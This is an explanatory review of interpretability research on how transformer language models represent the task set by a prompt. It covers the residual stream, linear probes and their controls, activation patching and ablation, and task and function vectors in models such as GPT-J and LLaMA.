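# Where task-relevant prompt information is represented in language model activations

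## What is being looked for inside the model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People direct it mainly through the text they write to it, called the prompt. A sentence or two at the start of the prompt can determine whether the model translates, summarises or answers a quiz. Between prompt and answer, the network computes intermediate vectors, called activations, for each piece of text at each stage of processing. The network itself stays the same from one prompt to the next, so the activations must contain information that determines which task it performs. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly tried to find this task-relevant information, describe its form, and test whether it can replace the prompt it came from.

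Some of the interest is practical, because many applications send the model identical instructions with every request. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) ask whether a single vector could replace that repeated text. One of their test prompts, "Give me the capital city of a country I name", is simple enough to follow through the whole network. If the user then names Italy, the answer should be Rome.

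### From the prompt to the next token

The network is usually a decoder-only transformer, which processes text strictly from left to right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though it notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. The instruction is about ten tokens long and "Italy" is one more, and chat models add formatting tokens around both. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In the original 2017 transformer, d was 512. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) report in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that it is 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

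The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. A layer has two working parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it, so the vector at a given position is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, its value at position i after layer l is

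stateᵢ = embeddingᵢ + (sum of attention outputs at i, layers 1 to l) + (sum of feedforward outputs at i, layers 1 to l)

Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays until a later layer cancels it. The stream has thousands of dimensions, so it can hold several pieces of information at once. At "Italy", for example, it can hold both the identity of the word and something about capitals.

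Attention works through heads, 128 per layer in Llama 3.1 405B. From the stream at every position a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. (The query vector of an attention head is a different thing from the user's query, "Italy".) To update position i, the head compares the query vector there with the key at every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values with those weights:

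αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ), taken over all j ≤ i

outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here dₖ is the length of the key vectors, and softmax exponentiates each score in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results. Another matrix maps the output back to length d before it is added to the stream. For example, a head at "Italy" might give a large weight to the position of "capital", and the stream at "Italy" would then receive a vector computed from the state at "capital".

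Attention is the only route by which the instruction can affect the processing of "Italy". The feedforward network processes each position separately, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a transformer that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another. After "Italy", such a model would predict whatever tends to follow "Italy" in ordinary text, whether or not an instruction about capitals came earlier.

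Because of the restriction to j ≤ i, no position receives anything from later ones. The activations at the ten instruction tokens are therefore the same whether the user goes on to name Italy, Peru or nothing, and any processing of the task at those positions happens before the country is available. For the same reason, the keys and values of earlier tokens never need recomputing, so software keeps them in memory, as the KV cache, while the model generates its answer token by token. Later tokens get everything they use from the prompt through this cache, so one could discard the text of the instruction, keep the cache, and get the same answer.

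The model predicts the next token by multiplying the residual stream at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Rome", the cross-entropy is about 0.1 when its probability was 0.9, and 4.6 when its probability was 0.01. Since the prediction comes from the last position alone, the effect of the instruction has to reach that position by the final layer. It could arrive as a description of the task, or as "Rome" if other positions or earlier layers have already retrieved the answer.

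### The task and the query

An instruction describes the task in ordinary language, such as "Give me the capital city of a country I name". The query is the item to which the task applies, such as "Italy". The query alone doesn't determine the task. Ardoin and colleagues use country names for several tasks, so "Italy" may call for its capital, ISO code, continent or currency. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that share a query. One prompt asks for the typical colour of an animal, and the other asks whether the same animal can fly. Because the animal is the same, a difference in the correct answer can only come from the instruction.

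A user can also set the task by giving worked examples, called demonstrations, instead of describing it, as in "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:". Picking up a task from demonstrations is the best-known form of in-context learning. The model's weights don't change in the process, so whatever it gains from the examples exists only in its activations.

Searching those activations for the task is a different problem for each of the two kinds of prompt. The instruction contains the word "capital", which specifies much of the task. No token in the demonstrations names the relation between the paired words, so if the model represents "country to capital" there, it must have constructed that representation from the pairs.

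### Present, decodable, used, sufficient

The claim that a model "represents" the task at some place can have four meanings, some much stronger than others, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

The weakest claim is that the information is present somewhere. No experiment is needed to show this for a prompt the model follows, because the KV cache holds a state for every prompt token at every layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a d of 12,288, so if the keys and the values of a layer's heads each add up to length d, the cache holds 2 × 96 × 12,288 numbers per token, or about 2.4 million. The ten-token instruction takes up about 24 million numbers, while a single activation has 12,288. The open question is how condensed and localized the task information is. The part that matters may collect at a few positions and layers, perhaps even in one vector, or it may stay spread over the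 whole prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues frame this as a choice between eager and just-in-time processing. In eager processing, the model builds a digest of the instruction before it reaches "Italy", for instance at the last instruction token. In just-in-time processing, it combines the words of the instruction with the query only after the query appears, and the computation is distributed over the model.

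Information is decodable at a site, meaning a particular position and layer, if a researcher can recover it from the activation there, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of what activations contain. They add that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. In the running example, a probe at the position of "capital" could tell prompts about capitals from prompts about currencies merely by recognising the word. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise points to earlier studies in which highly accurate probes relied on the format of the task instead of the property of interest.

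A site is used if the model's answer depends on the information there. Only an intervention can establish this, by changing the activation and checking whether the answer "Rome" changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat inferring that information is used because it can be decoded as one of the main inference errors, and they find the same problem in neuroscience. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

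Language models also show this gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models on relations between a concept and its parent in a hierarchy. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often reasonably decodable, but the directions that encoded it had only weak control over the words the model predicted. Activations can also affect the output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. At the final layer, probes recovered the count very well from the positions of the objects, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. Replacing activations at the middle layers flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little there. Because these were image models, the result shows that this can happen in a transformer, but not how often it happens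 with prompts. It is still enough to rule out searching only the sites where a probe scores well.

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, whether an activation affects the answer, from causal role, what it contributes. A successful intervention establishes only causal relevance. If corrupting the activation at "name" prevents a correct answer, the task may have been stored there, or the activation may have passed on something else the answer required, such as its expected format.

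The strongest claim is that a site alone is enough to produce the behaviour. To test this, researchers copy the site's activation into a run that lacks the instruction, a form of activation patching, and check whether the model now answers "Italy" with "Rome". An activation that passes is transferable. An activation from a run on Italy may contain only the answer "Rome", so a run on France is a better test. If the model still answers "Rome", the activation carried the task, but if it answers "Paris", the activation carried the answer from the France run.

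*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses small logical circuits to show that being used and being sufficient do not imply each other. To apply the argument to the example, suppose the positions of "capital" and "name" both carry the task and later layers can draw on either. Corrupting one position then leaves "Rome" in place, although each would suffice by itself. If later layers instead need one part of the task from "capital" and another part from "name", corrupting either position destroys the answer, and transplanting either alone has no effect. An experimenter who ran only the corruption test or only the transplant test would misjudge one of these cases.

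Sufficiency also comes in degrees, since a transplanted activation may raise the probability of "Rome" without restoring everything the prompt did. A common measure is the KL divergence, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, list among the popular choices for patching experiments. With P as the model's next-token probabilities under the full prompt and Q as those under the substitute, it is

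KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)), summed over all tokens w

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as Q gives too little probability to the tokens that P favours.

### Concepts as directions

If some site does hold the task, we still need to know in what form. Many methods in the field rely on the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, adding a vector that points in that direction adds the concept, and subtracting the vector removes it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, illustrate the idea with word vectors, where adding one fixed vector to "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen". They list country and capital among the relations for which researchers have found such a direction in Llama 2 7B, in this case from the representation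 of a country to that of its capital. A direction that means "the task is to name capitals" would be different, so evidence for either direction is not evidence for the other.

On this view, the natural way to compare two activations u and v is by the angle between them. Their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, regardless of their lengths. A value near 0 is weaker evidence of separate representations than it looks, because even random vectors are usually nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

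The strong version of the hypothesis is that all features a network uses are linear directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, has ample support, though Lee and colleagues object that such a loose claim is hard to refute.

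Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The capitals example may be a favourable case, because in GPT-J and OLMo 7B researchers found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but found none for relations whose members seldom do, such as company and CEO.

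## How can one tell that an activation carries information about the task?

One can use a linear probe to test whether task information is decodable at a site, or intervene on the activation there to test whether the model uses that information. Both tests can mislead, in different ways.

### Training a linear probe

To build a probe, an experimenter runs the model on many prompts, saves the activation at one site each time, and labels it with the task of that prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, took 100 activations for each of 14 tasks, such as finding an antonym or translating a word into French. They did this separately for each combination of layer and token. The usual linear probe computes

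P(task | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the activation, A is a matrix with one row per task, and b holds one offset per task. Training adjusts A and b to lower the cross-entropy on the labelled activations, and the language model itself stays fixed.

Li and colleagues held out a quarter of the activations to test their linear probe. High accuracy on the training set wouldn't show that the activations carry information about the task. Each activation has thousands of numbers and the training set has only 1,050 examples, so the probe could fit almost any labels, including random ones. On the held-out activations, guessing would score one in 14, or about 7%.

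A random split still puts very similar prompts in both the training and test sets, so a stricter test holds out whole topics. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the state at the last prompt token to predict what a request requires, such as looking something up or changing a booking. They trained on 1,600 requests and tested on 920, including 400 from five subject areas reserved for testing. The probes got all three labels of a request right in 92.5 to 94.8% of cases, depending on the model. They chose the best layer on a separate validation set, which avoided inflating the result by picking the layer with the highest test score.

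### Controls for what the probe itself contributes

A probe can also do well on held-out data by learning the task itself from activations that only identify the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. They also created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have encoded these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

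Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point gain in accuracy may come from memorisation. Selectivity can also rank sites differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Anyone who locates the task by choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy therefore risks being misled by memorisation.

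*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks hardly resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is simply to memorise each word's tag. The objection matters less if the control is designed to test for a shortcut that a particular probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a written chain of reasoning would restore the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have relied on position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control.

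A classifier trained on activations may identify the task only from the prompt's vocabulary, such as the word "capital". One way to check for this is to train another classifier on the text alone and measure its accuracy, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did with short character sequences. Another is to choose tasks whose prompts contain the same words, such as "Given a country, name its capital" and "Given a capital, name its country", so that a classifier that counts words does no better than chance. Word order still differs between these prompts, which is a reason to test on new phrasings as well.

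Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading vocabulary. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On this set the probes beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points, so the activations held information beyond which words appeared in the request. When Choo and colleagues asked the models to state the class of each request in the main test set, the models were much less accurate than their probes. Evidently, information that a probe extracts easily is not always available to the model when it answers.

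### Why a successful probe does not show use

The way a probe weights its inputs explains part of this gap. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by least squares. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions and derived the weight that the probe gives each one:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a small chance covariance can give a very large weight to a direction along which activations barely vary, even if the model never uses that direction.

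They tested this on Llama 2 7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. For pairs of people, they replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with the other's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a penalised probe it fell to 7.1, although that probe predicted birth years less well, with an error of 0.25 against 0.07. Those prediction errors were measured on the training data, which favours the unpenalised probe. However, the probe that predicted better also worked worse for intervention in a toy transformer for which they had enumerated every input up to length eight, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation.

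*Decodability is Not Causality* similarly found that some of the features a probe relies on affect the model's answers much more than others. The paper decomposed a true/false probe on Gemma 2 9B into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

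### Recovering the exact prompt

The KV cache contains the whole prompt, but even a single activation can identify the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. The theorem covers standard decoder-only transformers that start from random weights and train for a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the network's components are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness.

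Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random initialisation misses with probability one. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can always construct weights that give the two prompts different states. They then show that gradient descent can't move the weights into the measure-zero set.

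They also searched for collisions among the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, and none of the about 5 billion pairs were within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the states at all positions of one layer. It searches the vocabulary for the token that would produce the first state, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds on average. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are guaranteed to be invertible only over real text, not over arbitrary input vectors.

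None of this shows that the model uses the information. Two states count as different even if they are 0.001 apart in a direction that has no effect on later layers. The theorem also holds for an untrained network, whose states identify the prompt perfectly although the network can't name capitals. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from a successful probe because, as Hewitt and Liang had already pointed out, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. A probe can usefully show that the information is easy to extract, which is why its simplicity and the controls matter so much.

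### Patching a task into another run

An intervention compares three runs. Bigoulaeva and colleagues set them up as follows for written instructions:

1. In the clean run, the model gets the instruction and the query, and the experimenter saves the state at the last instruction token at some layer.
2. In the run without the prompt, the model gets a filler token and the same query.
3. The patched run repeats the second run, but the saved state overwrites the state of the filler token at the same layer.

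With m as some score for the correct answer, such as its logit, the effect of the site is

effect = m(patched run) − m(run without the prompt)

When the prompt contains demonstrations, the activation is usually taken at the final colon. The colon comes after the query, so the activation there may already encode the answer. Li and colleagues therefore extract the activation from prompts with a dummy query and patch it into a run on the real query.

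What a patching experiment can find depends on the comparison run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a prompt that differs from the clean one in a single respect. If the comparison prompt asks for the currency instead of the capital, patching finds the sites that distinguish those two tasks, but it misses information that both tasks need, such as the fact that a country name will follow. A filler token removes both kinds of information, so a patch has more to restore.

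*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) replaced the task prompts with uninformative ones. For demonstrations, the answers were shuffled among the examples. For instructions, the substitutes were random token strings, unrelated text or instructions for other tasks, each about as probable under the model as the original. The study identified nearly the same attention heads whichever substitute it used. Such robustness isn't guaranteed, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that both the method of corrupting the prompt and the output measure could change the results.

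### Replacing or adding, at one site or several

Patching as described so far replaces the whole state. At a filler token this destroys nothing useful, but at "Italy" it would also erase the state's information about the country. Davidson and colleagues instead add a vector to the residual stream, about a third of the way up the network, which leaves the existing contents in place. The length of the added vector then becomes a confounder. Most models did better with one vector from demonstrations and one from instructions than with either alone. But for some models and evaluations, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit came from adding a longer vector and not from extra information.

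Testing one site at a time underestimates the effect of information that several sites hold jointly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found pairs of layers whose joint effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects. Testing all combinations quickly takes a lot of compute, since ten instruction tokens in a 32-layer model give 320 sites and 51,040 pairs. Copying the whole KV cache of the instruction into the second run would always restore the answer, but it wouldn't show where the information is. A sufficiency result is more informative when the patched set is smaller. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

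### Removing information

Removal tests start from the clean run and damage it. In ablation, the experimenter overwrites an activation with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its value from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer the last option, because zero has no special meaning for an activation and a value from a real prompt tends to keep the model closer to its normal range.

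Removing activations also reveals earlier steps that transplanting them can miss. In a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Removal shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are needed, but only the neuron restores the answer when transplanted alone. Its activation in the clean run already reflects the results of the earlier steps, so a successful transplant from a late layer doesn't show that the task was computed there.

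Attention knockout blocks attention between two positions without editing the activations at either one. The experimenter sets the attention score from position i to position j to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the weight αᵢⱼ becomes zero. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) does this in every head of a layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used knockout on factual prompts and found that critical information from the words around the subject reached the last position at earlier layers than information from the subject itself. Knockout shows which positions information moves between and at which layers, but not what that information is.

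Blocking connections in one layer is seldom enough, because the information can pass through another layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) therefore blocked connections in several layers together. Blocking more connections does more general damage, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which blocks windows of four layers, adds controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. If cutting "Italy" off from the instruction ruins the answer, but cutting it off from an equally long irrelevant passage doesn't, general damage is unlikely to be the cause.

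A removal test that finds no effect is weak evidence that a site is unused, because another position may hold a copy of the task. Ablating the state at "capital" at layer 20 may have no effect if later tokens have already read from that position at layers 1 to 19. Models can also compensate during the run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when an experimenter disables the usual heads, and cite a measurement in which the backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss. The remaining 30% is often still visible, but a ranking of components by ablation effect would place the disabled heads far too low.

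### Effects that the intervention creates

Insertion can also mislead by producing the right answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular methods produce activations outside the range the model computes by itself. The geometry makes this hard to avoid. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point at distance √2·r from the centre.

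Grant and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, never the third. Adding the average difference between the two classes' activations to those of class B inputs makes the network classify them as A, but for one of the two kinds of B input, this works only by activating the third unit. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the added vector had reproduced the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues stress that many departures from natural activations are harmless, for example when later layers ignore them. They recommend reporting the size of these departures and repeating the test in different contexts.

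A related dispute concerns subspace patching, which replaces only the component of a state h along a chosen unit direction v:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the patched direction v can combine two unrelated perpendicular directions, v = (a + b)/√2. The activation's component along a differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output, while its component along b can affect the output but is the same in both prompts. If the prompts differ by Δ along a, patching along v changes the activation h to h′ = h + (Δ/2)(a + b). The added b component changes the answer, as if v encoded the feature. The paper found such a direction in a feedforward layer that contributed little to the behaviour in question.

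Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides are discussing directions that an optimiser found by searching for an effect on the output. Copying a whole residual-stream state avoids this problem because nobody selects a direction, and Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to it. The problem is a greater concern for vectors that researchers train to imitate a prompt.

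### Measuring how much of the prompt's effect returns

The size of an effect also depends on the output measure. Components add to the logits, and the softmax turns equal additions into very unequal changes in probability. Raising the logit of "Rome" by 2 lifts its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% in one context and from 27% to 73% in another. Reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top answer and 1/2 for the second, causes a similar distortion. Moving "Rome" from rank 1,000 to rank 100 gains 0.009, while moving it from second to first gains 0.5. Two patches that each contribute half of a logit increase can therefore show little effect separately but a large effect together.

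Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, though a patch can raise it merely by lowering the wrong answer's logit. Bigoulaeva and colleagues note that a raw logit can also mislead, because a vector with a very large norm can raise the logits of all tokens. Computing several measures takes little extra work, and disagreement between them suggests that at least one may be misleading.

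For a replacement of the prompt, the natural summary is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (method score − no-prompt score) / (full-prompt score − no-prompt score)

The normalized score is 0 if the replacement does nothing and 1 if it does as well as the prompt. Some work divides by the full-prompt score alone. Li and colleagues, for example, divide patched accuracy by accuracy on the full set of examples. Suppose one instruction asks for the sum in queries like "7 + 5 =", which the model mostly completes correctly anyway, and another asks for capitals. The ratio for sums would be high even if the replacement did nothing.

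| Task | No prompt | Full prompt | Inserted vector | Share of full-prompt accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 90% | 96% | 91.2% | 95% | 20% |
| Capitals | 4% | 96% | 91.2% | 95% | 95% |

For sums, a vector with no effect would still have reached 94% of full-prompt accuracy. One can correct for this by measuring how much of the gap between no-prompt and full-prompt accuracy the vector recovers, but this measure is unstable when the gap is small. If the prompt raises accuracy by only one percentage point on a test of 200 items, the gap is two items, so a single item shifts the result by half the gap.

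A vector can also recover much of the accuracy gap by conveying the answer format instead of the task. Suppose a model scores 0% when given only an animal's name, because it never answers "yes" or "no", and 95% when an instruction asks whether the animal can fly. If an inserted vector conveyed only "answer yes or no", the model would guess and score about 50% on a balanced test. That would recover about 53% of the gap without any information about flying. Bigoulaeva and colleagues separately score whether each answer is of a valid type, which helps detect such cases. Inserting a vector from a different yes/no task would test directly whether the format alone explains the recovery.

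## How does a prompt of worked examples become a task vector?

When a prompt contains only demonstrations, the model has to infer the task from them. Two groups independently found that a single vector can hold much of this inferred information, enough to make the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied a whole residual-stream state, now known as a task vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, summed the outputs of a few attention heads to make a function vector.

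### Copying a state from one prompt to another

Hendel and colleagues started from a hypothesis about how the model divides the work. At the last token, the early layers compute a vector θ from the demonstrations S, and the remaining layers apply it to the query x:

answer = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Nothing in an ordinary run enforces this division, because the last token can attend to both the demonstrations and the query at every layer. The experiment therefore separates the two steps. For antonyms it could go as follows:

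1. The model gets "hot → cold, up → down, tall → short, old →", where "old" is a dummy query. The experimenter saves the state at the last arrow after layer l.
2. In a new run the model gets only "big →", and the saved state overwrites the arrow's state after the same layer.
3. If the model answers "small" and not "young", the state carried the task.
4. The experimenter repeats this for every l on a development set and keeps the best layer.

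Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as changing a letter's case, translating a word or naming a capital. They used three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J, which range from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers, but accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all three. On average, the inserted vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, while the models reached only 10 to 20% without examples or the vector.

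For antonyms in LLaMA 13B, accuracy was 19% without examples, 74% with the vector and 80% with examples, so the vector recovered 90% of the gain from examples. Some results were much weaker than the averages. Pythia 2.8B translated 16% of English words into French without examples, 28% with the vector and 60% with examples, so the vector recovered only 27% of the gain. Some tasks hardly test the method because the model needs almost no help with them, as when LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list correctly 96% of the time without examples.

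Another test left the demonstrations in place but inserted a vector for a different task. With examples of the past tense in the prompt and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With examples of the next letter of the alphabet and a vector for capital letters, its output matched the vector's task 77% of the time. Although the later layers could still have read the demonstrations directly, they evidently rely mostly on the state at the arrow for these simple tasks.

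### Adding up the outputs of a few heads

Todd and colleagues also began with whole states. They averaged GPT-J's state at the last token over many antonym prompts. Adding this average at layer 12 in a run without examples produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a stronger vector, they then examined the attention heads, since only attention moves information between positions.

For each head h they computed the average output āₕ at the last token over prompts for the task. They then ran prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot → short, up → cold, tall → down, big →", and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average:

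score(h) = P(correct answer, with h replaced by āₕ) − P(correct answer)

If the replacement raises the probability of "small" from 2% to 6%, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over all prompts and tasks, so they chose one set of heads for every task. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs, which they added to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the network:

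v = Σ āₕ, summed over the chosen heads

state ← state + v

The results below are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, translation into French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Heads used | Layer | No examples: without → with vector | Shuffled examples: without → with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 9 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 15 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
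| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 26 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

These tests include only queries that the model answers correctly after ten examples, so the full-prompt score is 100%. When the prompt has no examples, adding the vector closes 55% of the gap to that score for GPT-J and 82% for Llama 2 70B. Shuffled examples still show what kind of answer to give, so the vector has less to add.

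Adding the average full state at layer 9 of GPT-J gave only 9.5% accuracy on prompts without examples. This doesn't contradict the result of Hendel and colleagues, who overwrote the state instead of adding to it and searched for the best layer. In both experiments, the vector worked best well before the last layers. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers computation in later layers rather than containing the answer, so enough layers must remain to do that computation.

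The vector also works in text that doesn't resemble a list of examples. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. Across 20 other prompt templates, average accuracy without examples was 40.0%, compared with 57.5% for the original template, so the format still matters somewhat.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a measure for choosing heads that needs no contrasting prompts, such as shuffled ones, and only one forward pass per prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads both by their effect on the answer, using Todd and colleagues' method, and by how consistently they represent a concept across formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 heads on the two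 rankings had almost no overlap. The heads that most affect the answer are therefore a poor guide to where the model represents the task independently of its format.

### What the vectors contain

Researchers can inspect such a vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a final state, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. In LLaMA 13B, "English" and "translate" scored highly for the French-to-English vector, though neither word was in the prompt. GPT-J's function vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and its antonym vector gave "lesser", "wrong" and "negate". But the list is often uninformative. GPT-J's English-to-French vector gave nonsense tokens, and Pythia 12B's task vector for capitals gave mostly single letters and words like "the".

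A function vector must contain more than the token scores behind these lists. Todd and colleagues tested whether favouring the right kind of output was enough by training substitute vectors to produce the same scores for the top 100 tokens. Antonym accuracy fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the substitute, while accuracy on capitals fell from 83.2% to 58.1%. The difference makes sense, because knowing that the answer to "Italy" is a capital city is nearly enough to find it, while knowing that the answer to "big" is an adjective helps very little. Substitutes that matched the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens reached 39.6% on antonyms but only 29.0% on capitals.

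Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues built a vector for naming the capital of the last item without any examples of that task:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

This vector reached 60%, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. Across eight combinations, the composed vector beat the extracted vector in seven but beat the ten prompt examples in only three. For translating the last item into French, it reached 6%, compared with 45% for the prompt examples. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) likewise found that in vision-language models, adding the vectors of subtasks approximates the vector of a more complex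 task.

### From recognising the task to performing it

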